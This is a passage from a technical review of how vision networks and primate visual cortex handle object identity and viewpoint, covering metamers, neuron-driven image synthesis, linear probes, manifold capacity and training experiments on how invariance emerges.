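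The architectures in both metamer studies date from 2022 or earlier, so the results may not carry over to newer networks such as DINOv3 or VGGT.

### Images unlike any photograph

People don't encounter late-stage metamers in daily life, and a network that responds oddly to noise might still recognise real cups perfectly well. Feather and colleagues partly accept this objection, because a network has so many adjustable weights that many different functions fit the training photographs equally well. It is therefore unsurprising that two systems agree on photographs and disagree on other images. But they reply that sensible changes to training and architecture brought the networks closer to people, which shows that the divergence is not inevitable. They give the same reply to the suggestion, which nobody can currently test, that each person might also have invariances that others don't share.

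The reply is reasonable, but it shows only that the gap can shrink, not that the gap affects the recognition of ordinary objects. The metamers are therefore strong evidence against treating a late stage as a model of what people perceive, but weak evidence about how well a network handles photographs. They matter more in practice when someone uses a network to design an image or a sound, because the optimisation can then produce something unlike any photograph or recording. Feather and colleagues give the example of systems that enhance sounds or images.

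A researcher could instead search only among natural-looking images. When Feather and colleagues added a term that favours smoothness, metamers from a standard AlexNet became more recognisable, though less recognisable than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet. They left such terms out of the main tests because the terms themselves could make the images recognisable and so hide what the network ignores.

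They also suggest a deeper explanation for the gap, that human vision may not discard viewing conditions. If the brain represents identity and pose along different directions, as DiCarlo and Cox proposed, far fewer images would match a photograph in every respect, and those that did would look more like it. Networks trained on several tasks at once might learn such a code, but most of the networks in these experiments had a single objective.

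### Steering images with a neuron's firing rate

No one can make a metamer for a person or a monkey, because that would require recording all the activity in a brain area and calculating how each pixel affects it. Activation maximisation needs much less, since an experimenter can show a monkey some images, record how strongly one neuron fires, and use the result to choose the next images.

Researchers can instead pick the pictures by hand, but their own ideas about objects may then determine the answer. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, the neuroscientist Binxu Wang warns that calling a neuron a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat can be misleading.

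Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used two generative models, which are networks that turn a list of numbers into an image. DeePSim takes 4,096 numbers and mostly produces textures without whole objects. BigGAN takes 256 and produces realistic pictures centred on an object. An evolutionary algorithm proposed lists of numbers, a monkey saw each resulting image for 100 milliseconds, and the algorithm used the firing rates to propose new lists more likely to raise firing. Two searches, one with each model, ran at the same time for the same neuron or small group of neurons. Wang and Ponce analysed 154 of these pairs in two monkeys and counted a search as successful if the firing rate rose significantly.

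| Area | Successful searches, textures | Successful searches, objects |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

BigGAN is also less flexible than the other generator. It reproduces arbitrary photographs poorly and tends to draw an object whatever the target, so it may have failed in V1 only because it could not put the right edge in the right place. The object images also evoked stronger responses at the start, which left less room for improvement. But the final firing rates followed the same pattern as the success rates. They were higher for textures in V1 and V4, with no clear difference in posterior IT.

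For one site in posterior IT, optimising images with DeePSim produced a brown curved surface, while BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass. The site responded about equally to both. Wang and Ponce argue that such pairs share a local feature, here a curved edge found in both the surface and the bird's neck. On this account, the site is selective for the edge and tolerates changes to almost everything else in the picture, including whether it shows a whole object.

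Their measurements support this only modestly. They mapped which regions of each image best predicted the firing rate. The maps for the two images from the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for images from different sites. The difference is statistically reliable, but a correlation of 0.13 is low enough that some neurons could well respond to unrelated things, as polysemantic units in networks do.

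In posterior IT, the optimised textures evoked stronger firing between 50 and 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, and the optimised objects evoked stronger firing from 110 milliseconds on. Averaging over the whole response hid this switch. In convolutional networks, by contrast, textures activated the units more than objects did in every layer tested, including the final layer, which classifies the object, although the gap narrowed in the deepest layers.

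The image that excites a neuron most does not by itself show what the neuron ignores, so Wang and Ponce also measured responses to similar images. In *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (2022), they had already found smooth, bell-shaped tuning around neurons' preferred synthetic images. In the new experiments, they started from the final BigGAN image and changed it step by step along 10 to 20 independent directions. Of 1,088 directions tested, 445 changed the firing rate significantly. When the search had raised the firing rate strongly, the response usually peaked at or near the final image.

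Moving along the other 643 directions changed the image without detectably changing the firing, so these directions are the natural place to look for invariance. But neurons' responses are noisy, so a real effect can go undetected. Significant changes were also about half as common where the search had ended on an image that drove the neuron only weakly, which suggests that many of the 643 results reflect a poor starting image rather than invariance. Distinguishing invariance from these other explanations would take repeated measurements along the same directions, starting from images that already drive the neuron strongly.

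## Reading identity and pose from whole layers

Metamers show what a whole layer ignores. To find out what it still contains, researchers fit a readout to all its activations at once. The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. To detect cups, a researcher adjusts the weights and the constant until $s$ is high for cups and low for everything else. The network itself does not change.

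A probe can fit its training images without working on new ones. In a layer with 4,000 units, some set of weights will usually fit any labels for 1,000 photographs, even random labels. The probe therefore has to be scored on images it wasn't trained on, and in a test of invariance those images should show the objects from views that weren't in the training set.

For example, suppose a researcher fits a probe to the four cup units using only the front view, and its weights end up matching that view's activations of 1.0, 0.2, 0 and 0.2. The probe then gives 1.08 for the front, 0.4 for either side and 0.08 for the back, so with a threshold of 0.7 it detects the cup only from the front. Equal weights would detect the cup from every side, but the front view alone is not enough to find them.

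Bakry and colleagues fitted readouts to AlexNet's activations for turntable photographs taken from 30 and 60 degrees above the horizontal, then tested them on new objects photographed from 45 degrees. A linear readout of the object's category improved up to the first of the three final layers, where it was right about 90 percent of the time. Pose was easiest to recover from the middle layers, but a readout still scored about 63 percent in the first two of the final layers. Bakry and colleagues conclude that the network mostly keeps the views of an object apart until its last layer, which collapses them. However, their pose readout was nonlinear, so its success does not show that pose is linearly decodable. The test was also easier than one with views outside the training range, because 45 degrees lies between the two training angles.

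Reading pose with a linear probe takes an extra step because 359 degrees and 1 degree are nearly the same direction but very different numbers. Researchers therefore fit two probes, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine, and calculate the angle from the pair. In the cup example, the first unit minus the third gives the cosine at all four angles, and the second minus the fourth gives the sine. Linear readouts can therefore recover both identity and pose from the same small layer.

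### Dividing up the variance

An older method compares object and viewpoint without fitting a probe. Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, rendered almost 2,900 computer models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds, and passed the pictures through three convolutional networks. They had a picture of every model under every condition, so they could average over one factor to isolate the other. After subtracting the overall average, they wrote a layer's activations for object $o$ in view $v$ as

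$$F(o, v) = F_{\text{object}}(o) + F_{\text{view}}(v) + \Delta(o, v).$$

Here $F_{\text{object}}(o)$ is the average for one object over all views, $F_{\text{view}}(v)$ is the average for one view over all objects, and $\Delta$ is whatever remains. These parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance.

For example, suppose a unit gives 5 for a mug seen from the left and 3 from the right, and 3 and 1 for a teacup. The overall mean is 3. The mug averages 1 above it and the teacup 1 below, and the left and right views differ from it by the same amounts. Object and view therefore account for half the variance each, leaving none for $\Delta$. If the unit instead gives 4 and 2 for the mug but 2 and 4 for the teacup, both objects and both views average 3, so all the variance is in $\Delta$. This unit responds to a combination of object and view, such as a handle that points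 towards the camera.

In AlexNet, the shares changed as follows over the last convolutional stage and the next two layers. "Object" means which chair or car is shown, and "view" is the average over separate experiments with rotation, position and size.

| Stage | Object | View | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional stage | 28.2% | 26.4% | 45.0% |
| Next layer | 40.3% | 19.4% | 40.3% |
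| Layer after that | 49.4% | 15.6% | 35.0% |

The other two networks followed the same pattern. AlexNet's activations in the middle row of the table were also largely the same for left-facing and right-facing objects, much like the responses of neurons in the face patch AL.

Aubry and Russell checked the result on 1,000 photographs of chairs by finding, for each one, the rendered picture with the most similar activations. The match's orientation was correct to within 20 degrees for 60 percent of the photographs at the convolutional stage, 39 percent at the next layer and 26 percent at the last layer in the table. Choosing an angle at random would be correct about 11 percent of the time.

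Information about the view can remain even when its share of the variance shrinks. The variance due to the view may have stayed the same while differences between objects grew. A property that accounts for 1 percent of the variance can also be perfectly decodable if it has a direction of its own. The photograph test has a similar weakness, because overall similarity depends mostly on whatever varies most, so it can miss a weaker signal that a fitted probe could pick out.

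### Viewing direction beyond the training cameras

A probe for pose may be accurate only because it uses a simple cue: as a camera circles two objects, their positions in the image change, and those positions alone could reveal the camera's direction. Ding (2026) removes this cue in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, a single-author preprint. Each rendered scene contains a red and a blue sphere of equal size on a checkered floor. For every camera position, the software adjusts the camera's aim and zoom so that the centres of the spheres fall on the same two pixels. Perspective, shading, shadows and apparent size still change. The target is $\alpha$, the camera's horizontal angle relative to the pair of spheres.

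Ding tested eight trained models without altering them. Four were diffusion models, which generate images from noise by removing it step by step: PixArt-α, Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DiT-XL/2. The others were DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE, a network that learned by filling in hidden patches. For each sphere, Ding averaged the activations in a small square at its centre, then used 33 scenes to fit linear readouts for the cosine and sine of $\alpha$.

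The training cameras lay on circles that passed through both spheres. The test cameras lay on ellipses around 8 new scenes, and some of them were far from any training camera. Ding counts a view as outside the training range if the nearest training camera is at least half as far away as the spheres are from each other. For comparison, a small neural network received direct measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows. The average errors, in degrees, were:

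| Source of the readout | Within the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| PixArt-α | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| SigLIP | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| CLIP | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| Measured outlines and shadows | 2.4 | 63.4 |

Within the training range, a few measurements did as well as any of the models, so an ordinary test would have shown nothing about what the models had learned. Outside that range, the measurements failed, but seven of the eight models stayed within 6 to 8 degrees of the correct angle. Random guesses would be off by 90 degrees on average.

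Ding also fitted linear readouts to each model's activations before the first layer of processing, and outside the training range these were wrong by 73 to 98 degrees. The models' processing must therefore make the direction easier to extend to new cameras, so their advantage does not come simply from having thousands of numbers. The views were new only to the readouts, though, since the models' training images probably included similar angles.

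Success also depended on the objects' shape. With cylinders in place of spheres, the error outside the range rose to 68 degrees for PixArt-α and 55 for DINOv2. With cubes whose faces lined up with the pair, it was 34 degrees for PixArt-α and 70 for DINOv2. The visible top of a cylinder changes with the camera's height as well as its direction, and every test view outside the range came from a height that no training camera had used near that direction. A readout that had learned to use the cylinder's top would therefore fail. Ding's scenes don't let us separate the effect of a new height from the effect of a new position.

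### One plane for many scenes

A readout can recover the direction even if each scene represents it in a different way, as long as some set of weights works for all of them. Ding therefore made a more specific test. For each camera path, Ding subtracted the average activations, which removes whatever stays constant along the path, and fitted

$$\tilde h(\alpha) \approx W \begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha \\ \sin\alpha \end{pmatrix}$$

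with the same matrix $W$ for every scene. The two columns of $W$ define a plane in the space of activations. If the model fits, the activations trace a circle in this plane as the camera goes round. In the cup example, the columns would be (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and they would account for almost all of the change.

For new scenes, the plane explained 87 percent of the remaining variance in the difference between the two spheres' activations in Stable Diffusion 3, 71 percent in PixArt-α and 41 percent in SigLIP, with the other models in between. In PixArt-α, a plane fitted to either sphere alone explained only 5 percent. That makes sense because a sphere has no front or back, and $\alpha$ describes how the pair is arranged relative to the camera. The result therefore concerns the layout of a scene more than the pose of a single object.

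Models with stronger planes did not always have more accurate readouts. MAE and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had two of the most accurate readouts, but their planes explained only about half the variance. Stable Diffusion 3 had the strongest plane but was the only model whose readout extrapolated poorly.

In PixArt-α, the plane changed little when the lighting or the floor varied from scene to scene. The plane from the red and blue spheres worked as well on scenes with other colours as a plane fitted to those colours. Planes for cylinders and cubes overlapped only partly with the sphere plane. Ding points out that anything that varies smoothly as a camera goes round will partly follow a cosine and a sine, so finding a plane within one scene is not surprising. Finding that one plane worked for scenes with different sizes and spacings is more informative, but image cues that change with $\alpha$ in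 the same way in every scene would also produce a shared plane, without any abstract code for direction.

The shared plane disappeared when Ding replaced the spheres with scans of real household objects under realistic lighting. Each pair of objects still had its own plane, which explained about a quarter of the variance on a camera path not used in the fitting. Readouts fitted within a single scene were accurate to a few degrees inside the range of their training cameras but failed outside it.

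Some readouts fitted across many scenes still worked on the scanned objects. With the smallest averaging square, the readout for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was off by 14 degrees outside the range and the one for MAE by 22, compared with 42 for the measured outlines and shadows. The readouts for PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3 were no better than chance. So direction can be decoded from real objects even without a shared plane. A readout needs only a few directions that reliably follow the angle, while the plane has to explain much of the change. With 33 scenes for fitting and only 8 for testing, the models could easily rank differently on another set of objects.

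### Editing the plane in PixArt-α

None of this shows that a model uses the direction. Ding tested whether PixArt-α does by editing activations at block 6 of 28, where the plane abruptly became strong. A block is one attention layer and the processing that follows it. Ding replaced each sphere's position in the plane with the average position, which erased the plane's information about direction. Ding then used probes fitted on unedited activations to try to read the direction from later blocks.

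| Edit at block 6 | Error at block 7 | Error at block 12 | Error at the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7° | 6.2° | 7.1° |
| Erase the plane | 36.6° | 15.4° | 13.1° |
| Erase six other directions | 8.8° | 5.7° | 8.2° |
| Move to the opposite side of the plane | 95.2° | 46.7° | 28.8° |

The six other directions contained at least as much variance as the plane, and erasing them disturbed the model's output almost four times as much. The direction was still readable afterwards, so the effect is specific to the plane.

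Ding concludes that direction information in later blocks passes largely through the plane. The jump in error from 7 to 37 degrees is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Each transformer block adds its result to its input, so block 7 receives the erased values from block 6, and a probe fitted to the original values will fail whether or not block 7 uses the erased values. The error in the last block, which is more informative, was about twice its usual size but still far below chance, so later blocks must have recovered much of the direction from elsewhere, probably from the floor and shadows, which Ding had left unchanged. The result of moving the spheres to the opposite side of the plane also suggests that later blocks recovered the original direction. If they had used the new direction, the error would have approached 180 degrees, but it fell to 29.

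Ding then tried to turn the camera in generated pictures. Ding first worked backwards from 16 test pictures to noise from which PixArt-α should regenerate them. PixArt-α regenerated eight of them faithfully, and Ding generated these again while holding the spheres' positions in the plane at the values for a view 90 or 180 degrees away. The view turned by at most 7 degrees. Instead, the material of the spheres, the shadows and the texture of the floor changed.

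A second attempt adjusted the picture during generation in whatever way would move the probe's reading towards the requested direction. The reading came within 10 degrees of its target, but the camera did not move, and the spheres only changed colour. The spheres occupy 5 percent of the picture but received 42 percent of the adjustment, because the probe reads only from them.

A probe that reads a variable accurately may therefore be useless for controlling it. But the edits covered only the patches inside the spheres, so a viewpoint code spread across the whole picture could still control the output. A probe would need to read from the floor and background as well to find such a code.

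### How many objects a layer can separate

A probe for cups shows that one object can be separated from the others. The untangling hypothesis makes a broader prediction, that a good layer makes almost any grouping of objects easy to read. Manifold capacity measures this. Take a layer with $N$ units and show it $P$ objects, each in many views. Toss a coin for each object to assign it, with all its views, to one of two groups, and check whether a flat boundary can separate the groups. With few objects it nearly always can, and with too many it nearly never can. The capacity is the ratio at which success gives way to failure,

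$$C = \frac{P}{N}.$$

*Neural population geometry* (2021) describes manifold capacity as the critical number of linearly separable manifolds per neuron. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* uses the same test of linear separability, with each manifold randomly assigned to one of two classes, to judge how useful a layer's object manifolds are to a downstream linear classifier.

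If every object is a single point, as in an exactly invariant layer, the capacity is 2. In a layer with 100 units, a boundary through the origin can produce almost every grouping of 150 points, exactly half of the groupings of 200 points, and only about 1 in 1,000 of the groupings of 250. This drop becomes sharper as the number of units grows.

Objects that vary with the view are harder to separate because the boundary has to keep every view on the correct side. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, worked out by how much. Suppose that the activations for each object vary along a straight line of unlimited length, and that each object has its own line in a random direction. Any boundary that a line crosses at an angle will have part of that line on the wrong side. The boundary must therefore run parallel to all $P$ lines, which uses up $P$ of the $N$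 dimensions. What remains is the problem of separating $P$ points in $N - P$ dimensions, where the capacity is 2, so

$$P = 2(N - P), \qquad \frac{P}{N} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

If each object varies along $D$ directions, the same reasoning gives $P = 2(N - PD)$, or a capacity of $1/(D + \tfrac12)$.

Real variation has limits. Chung and colleagues describe its extent by a radius $R$, measured relative to the distance between the centres of different objects. For a line segment, the capacity is

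$$C = \frac{1}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan R},$$

and for a ball with $D$ dimensions and a radius of 1, it is $2/(D+1)$. In a layer with 1,000 units, that makes:

| Shape of each object's manifold | Capacity | Separable objects |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 2 | 2,000 |
| Line segment, radius 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Line of unlimited length | 0.67 | 667 |
| Ball with 9 dimensions, radius 1 | 0.2 | 200 |
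| Ball with 99 dimensions, radius 1 | 0.02 | 20 |

When the number of dimensions is large and the radius is not very small, a simple approximation holds:

$$C \approx \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D}.$$

Halving the dimension doubles the capacity. Halving the radius from 1 to 0.5 raises $1 + R^{-2}$ from 2 to 5, which multiplies the capacity by 2.5, but halving it from 4 to 2 raises the capacity by only about 18 percent.

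In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017), Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky extended the theory from balls to manifolds of any shape, including those of real objects. For each grouping, the best boundary depends on at most one point from each object, called its anchor point, which lies in the manifold or between parts of it. When the grouping changes, the anchor point usually moves. The effective radius describes how far the anchor points spread from the centre, and the effective dimension how many directions they spread in. Variation that never brings a view close to any boundary therefore has little effect on either measure.

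### Capacity from layer to layer

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, 2020) measured these quantities in AlexNet and other convolutional networks. They treated each ImageNet category as one object, represented by photographs that scored highly for that category. In AlexNet, the effective dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last layer before the output, and the effective radius fell from above 1.4 at the pixels to 0.8.

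The approximate formula gives a capacity of about 0.019 for $D = 80$ and $R = 1.4$, or 19 objects for every 1,000 units. For $D = 20$ and $R = 0.8$, the capacity is about 0.128, or 128 objects for every 1,000 units. The smaller dimension multiplies the capacity by 4, and the smaller radius multiplies it by 1.7. This agrees with Cohen and colleagues, who identify the drop in dimension as the main source of the improvement.

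The low starting value is about what random points would give. With $M$ random points for each object, the capacity is $2/M$. The high-scoring photographs were the top 10 percent of roughly 1,000 per category, so $M$ is about 100 and the capacity for random points is about 0.02. In their pixels, photographs of pandas therefore have no more in common than photographs picked at random. Cohen and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling the photographs between categories, which made no difference at the pixels but removed the improvement in later layers. A network with random weights improved very little from layer to layer, so the gain came mainly from training.

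The photographs in a category show different animals as well as different views, so these measurements do not isolate invariance to viewing conditions. Cohen and colleagues therefore shifted or sheared single photographs by varying amounts, so that only the viewing condition changed. Capacity again rose through the network, most of all in the last layers. The gain was bigger for larger ranges of shifts or shears, reaching almost a hundredfold. This is better evidence that tolerance grows through the network, but it covers only changes within the image plane, not rotation in depth.

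In practice, researchers have a fixed set of objects, so they reduce the number of dimensions instead of adding objects until the boundary fails. They do this by projecting the activations onto fewer and fewer random dimensions. If 50 objects remain separable about half the time in 400 random dimensions, the capacity is 50/400 = 0.125.

In 2025, Chou and colleagues used capacity to follow networks during training. They trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on small photographs in ten categories and varied how much its inner layers could change. Accuracy on new photographs improved even when the inner weights hardly changed, because a network can learn to classify using mostly the features it started with. Capacity rose more when the features could change too, so researchers can use it to distinguish networks that have reorganised their inner representations from those that have mainly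 learned to use the old ones.

### What capacity leaves out

Capacity depends on whether a boundary exists for all the views in the collection, and doesn't measure performance on new views. A boundary that separates 100 photographs of each object might misclassify the next one. Chung and colleagues state that they did not address generalisation from a limited sample of a manifold. The usual definition also allows a boundary that passes extremely close to some views, where a little noise would cause mistakes, although the theory can require a minimum distance between the boundary and the views.

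Capacity is also limited as a measure because it relies on random groupings. Separating cups and dogs from chairs and cars counts as much as separating animals from objects, though few animals or people would need the first distinction. A layer that places all animals close together makes it easier to tell animals from objects, but its capacity can be lower because many random groupings split the animals up. It could still be more useful than a layer with a higher capacity.

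Capacity also says little about whether a layer keeps pose or discards it. Suppose each of the objects in a layer with 1,000 units varies without limit over a plane as it turns. If each object has a plane of its own, the formula with $D = 2$ gives a capacity of 0.4, or 400 objects. If all the objects share one plane, the boundary has to run parallel to only two directions in total, and the count becomes

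$$P = 2(1{,}000 - 2) = 1{,}996.$$

An exactly invariant layer could separate 2,000 objects. A layer in which objects share the directions for pose can therefore keep the pose and still separate almost as many, but a measurement would hardly distinguish the two capacities. The spheres in Ding's experiment resemble this shared case, and the scanned objects resemble the case where the directions are not shared. Real objects vary over a limited range, however, so keeping their pose would reduce capacity less than this calculation suggests.

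### A capacity for size and position

To find out whether the pose survives, researchers need a similar measure for pose itself. Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, replace the boundary between two groups with a weighted sum that has to give the right number. For example, all pictures with a small object might have to give a value near 1 and all pictures with a large object a value near 5, whatever else changes in the picture. If $y$ is the correct value for a response $h$, the weights $w$ have to satisfy

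$$|w \cdot h - y| \le \varepsilon$$

for every response, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. As before, the capacity is the largest ratio of $P$ to $N$ at which suitable weights exist, but $P$ now counts values of the variable instead of objects.

Slatton and colleagues applied this to existing recordings from monkeys viewing objects on varied backgrounds. They divided the range of sizes into five intervals and took 15 pictures from each, letting the object's position, its other pose settings and the background vary. They did the same for horizontal and vertical position. If weights that work for all five intervals require at least 50 random dimensions, the capacity is 5/50 = 0.1, and if they require only 25, it is 0.2.

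For all three variables, capacity rose from the pixels to V4 and again from V4 to IT. A linear readout of size or position therefore needs fewer dimensions in IT than in V4, even though IT is the area thought to have the most invariant responses. This supports DiCarlo and Cox's view over the suggestion that the ventral stream's main function is to discard such information.

Slatton and colleagues interpret the result as the number of neurons that a later brain area would need to read the variable to a given accuracy. This interpretation is a little generous because each random dimension mixes signals from all the recorded neurons, and a later neuron that received input from only 25 of them might do worse. The capacity would also be at least 5/75, or about 0.07, even if the responses were unrelated to size, because the five intervals contain 15 pictures each, and 75 dimensions are normally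 enough to give 75 pictures any values.

The calculation uses every picture to find the weights, so it does not show that the weights would work on a new picture. An earlier analysis of the same recordings tested linear readouts on held-out pictures, and the readouts of size and position improved in the same order, from pixels to V4 to IT.

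## Training experiments on where invariance comes from

A linear probe can show that a layer separates cups from bowls in every view, but not why it does. To find the cause, researchers train several systems that differ in one respect, such as the images, the labels or the architecture, and compare the results. If everything else is equal, that difference must have caused any gap between them. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effects of anything else that changes during training. If more varied images improve recognition and also make units more invariant, the images caused both, but the invariance may not have caused the improvement.

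### Unseen combinations of object and view

In *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks to name both an object and the direction of view. Their images form a grid with a row for each category and a column for each view. One dataset has five car models and five ranges of viewing angle, giving 25 cells. They left five cells, one from each row and column, out of training. A network might see a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, and then have to recognise a Thunderbird from the side.

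Madan and colleagues varied how many of the other 20 cells each network trained on while keeping the total number of pictures constant. Each car appears in two views with 10 cells and in four with 20, but with 20 each cell supplies half as many pictures. Networks trained on more cells did slightly worse on new pictures from familiar cells, where the task had become more varied, and much better on cells they had never seen. The same happened with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and with handwritten digits in different sizes and positions. In a separate check, they ruled out the explanation that the training views had simply moved closer to the test views.

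Since the amount of data did not change, the greater variety must have caused the improvement. But the improvement was in the geometric mean of the category and view accuracies. Neither accuracy rose consistently on its own, and Madan and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of cells.

They also compared a shared architecture, in which both tasks used the same convolutional layers and the network branched only at the end, with a separate one, in which each task had its own network. The shared version did as well or slightly better on familiar cells, but the separate version did much better on unseen cells in all five types of convolutional network tested. Networks that branched partway fell in between. Doubling the width of the shared network made little difference, so the separate version's advantage did not come just from having more units.

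A shared network has to keep identity and pose in the same layers, as DiCarlo and Cox think IT does. The experiment shows that this can make generalisation worse when a network learns both tasks from scratch on a small set of objects. It doesn't show that every such code generalises badly.

### Units that specialise

To explain these results, Madan and colleagues measured how each unit in the last convolutional layer responded to every cell of the grid. They scaled its average activations to lie between 0 and 1 and found the category that activated it most. If $\hat a$ is the unit's average for that category and $\bar a$ its average for all the others, its selectivity and its invariance to view are

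$$S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}),$$

where $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are its highest and lowest activations across the views of its preferred category. The specialisation score is $\sqrt{S \times I}$. A unit that is more selective for view than for category gets the same score with the two roles exchanged.

The first of the four cup units gives 1.0, 0.2, 0 and 0.2 as the cup turns. If it gives 0 for all other objects, it has $S = 1$ but $I = 0$, so its score is 0. A unit that gives 1.0 for every view of the cup and 0.2 for everything else has $S = 0.67$ and $I = 1$, so its score is 0.82. The score is therefore high only for units that have both properties.

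In the shared networks, about half the units specialised in category and half in view. The typical specialisation score rose as the networks trained on more cells, and was higher in separate networks than in shared ones. Accuracy on unseen cells followed the same pattern, and Madan and colleagues conclude that specialisation makes this generalisation possible.

That is plausible, but they did not manipulate specialisation. The invariance score also uses the whole grid, including cells the network never trained on. If a network fails to recognise the Thunderbird from the side, its Thunderbird units probably respond weakly there, which lowers their score. Some of the agreement between score and accuracy may therefore come from measuring the same failure twice. A stronger test would compute the score from familiar cells only, or silence the specialised units and check whether accuracy falls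 more on unseen cells than on familiar ones.

### Transfer to new objects

In Madan and colleagues' main experiments, the networks had already seen every category from some side. People can often recognise an unfamiliar object in a new position or size after seeing it once. In *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) call this ability online invariance and test whether ordinary convolutional networks can learn it.

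Seven networks learned to classify grey, untextured computer models from ten categories, such as buses, bottles and tables. The training objects for each network varied in one way: position, size, rotation in the picture, brightness, contrast or viewpoint. The test used ten new categories, including chairs and guitars. Each network received a target picture and five candidates, one of which showed the same object under a different viewing condition. The network's answer was the candidate whose last-layer activations were most similar to the target's. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

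The networks scored about 90 percent for every change except viewpoint, where they scored about 70. The viewpoint score fell to about 60 percent when photographs of real objects replaced the computer models. Five training objects per category, 50 in total, worked as well as several hundred. Adding more untransformed objects did not help, so the variation in viewing condition was what mattered.

The invariance was also specific to the kind of change the networks saw in training. Networks that had learned to tolerate rotation handled changes in size no better than networks trained on unvaried images. Tolerance carried over only between brightness and contrast.

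The gap between viewpoint and the other changes fits simulations by Leibo and colleagues, in which experience with one family of objects improved invariance to rotation in depth only for that family.

An eighth network learned, without category names, to judge whether two pictures showed the same object. On new categories, it was right 83 percent of the time when the viewpoint changed and at least 95 percent of the time for the other transformations (chance is 50 percent). A version trained without transformations stayed near 50 percent, but this is a weak comparison because its "same" pairs were always identical pictures, so it could learn to answer "different" whenever any pixel changed.

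Biscione and Bowers also corrected for networks that make all objects look alike. If $I$ is the average similarity between two versions of one object and $U$ the average similarity between different objects, the corrected invariance is

$$\frac{I - U}{1 - U}.$$

With $I = 0.9$ and $U = 0.6$, the score is 0.75. It drops to 0 if a turned car is no more like the original car than a horse is. The trained networks' scores stayed high over most of the range of each change, while the other networks' scores fell quickly.

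All these tests compare activations inside the network. The researchers did not train the network to name the new categories because further training can erase what a network has already learned. The experiment shows that training on a few transformed objects is enough to make a network invariant to the same transformations of new objects, but not that this invariance survives when the network learns another task.

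### How left and right profiles come to match

Training can also produce an invariance that nobody intended. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* investigates why some layers respond similarly to the left and right profiles of a face, as neurons in the face patch AL do. The researchers first gave AlexNet nine views of each of 225 computer-modelled objects, ranging from one profile to the other. For each layer, they made a table of how much the activations differed between every two views, then correlated it with the same table flipped left to right. The correlation is high if the layer distinguishes a profile from a front view but not one profile from the other.

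For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the score was below 0.1 in all the convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 in the layer after them. Cars and boats scored high from the first layer on, because their front and back halves are roughly symmetrical too. Fruits and flowers scored low throughout. They have no clear plane of symmetry and look much the same from all sides, so there was little tuning to view.

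A photograph of a dog facing left is as natural as its mirror image, and both carry the label "dog", so training rewards units that detect a snout whichever way it points. Mirroring the photograph also mirrors the map of such a unit's activations across the image, which makes the layer equivariant to reflection. The next layer pools activations from all positions, which turns the equivariance into invariance. For example, a snout unit might give 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0 at four positions from left to right for one photograph, and 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9 for its mirror image. The average is 0.25 both times. A unit that detected only left-pointing snouts would give 0.9 for one image and nothing for the other, so the averages would differ.

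Two results support the second step. Replacing AlexNet's learned connections after the convolutional layers with a plain average gave nearly the same result. Cutting out the image regions that mattered most and shuffling them left the tuning mostly intact, so the tuning depends more on local parts than on their arrangement.

To test the first step, the researchers trained four networks with the same architecture. The first learned ten categories of animals and vehicles, without any mirrored copies of the photographs, and the second learned the digits in photographs of house numbers. For the third, they mirrored half of the digits but kept the labels, so a backwards 7 still counted as a 7. The fourth was trained on the same pictures as the third, but with a separate category for each backwards digit.

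The first and third networks developed mirror-symmetric tuning for faces, and the second and fourth hardly did. None had trained on a set of faces. The third and fourth are especially well matched, since they trained on the same pictures and only the labels differed. The fourth had 20 categories instead of 10, but this is unlikely to explain its result, because the second had 10 and also showed little mirror-symmetric tuning.

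In these networks, having to ignore left and right causes the tuning, provided that a later layer pools over positions. The researchers claim only that these conditions are sufficient, so the tuning could also arise in other ways. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet did not show the effect. The experiment does not establish that AL gets its tuning this way, but this can be tested. If the explanation applies to monkeys, parts of IT outside the face patches should respond alike to mirror-image views of chairs and other symmetrical objects.

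### Learning from successive views

These networks learned from labels which pictures belonged together, and the same-different network received that information directly. A young animal needs another source, which could be timing, because two images that reach the eye within a second of each other usually show the same object. Peter Földiák proposed a learning rule based on this idea for tolerance to position, and Edmund Rolls extended it to other viewing conditions in VisNet, a model with several layers.

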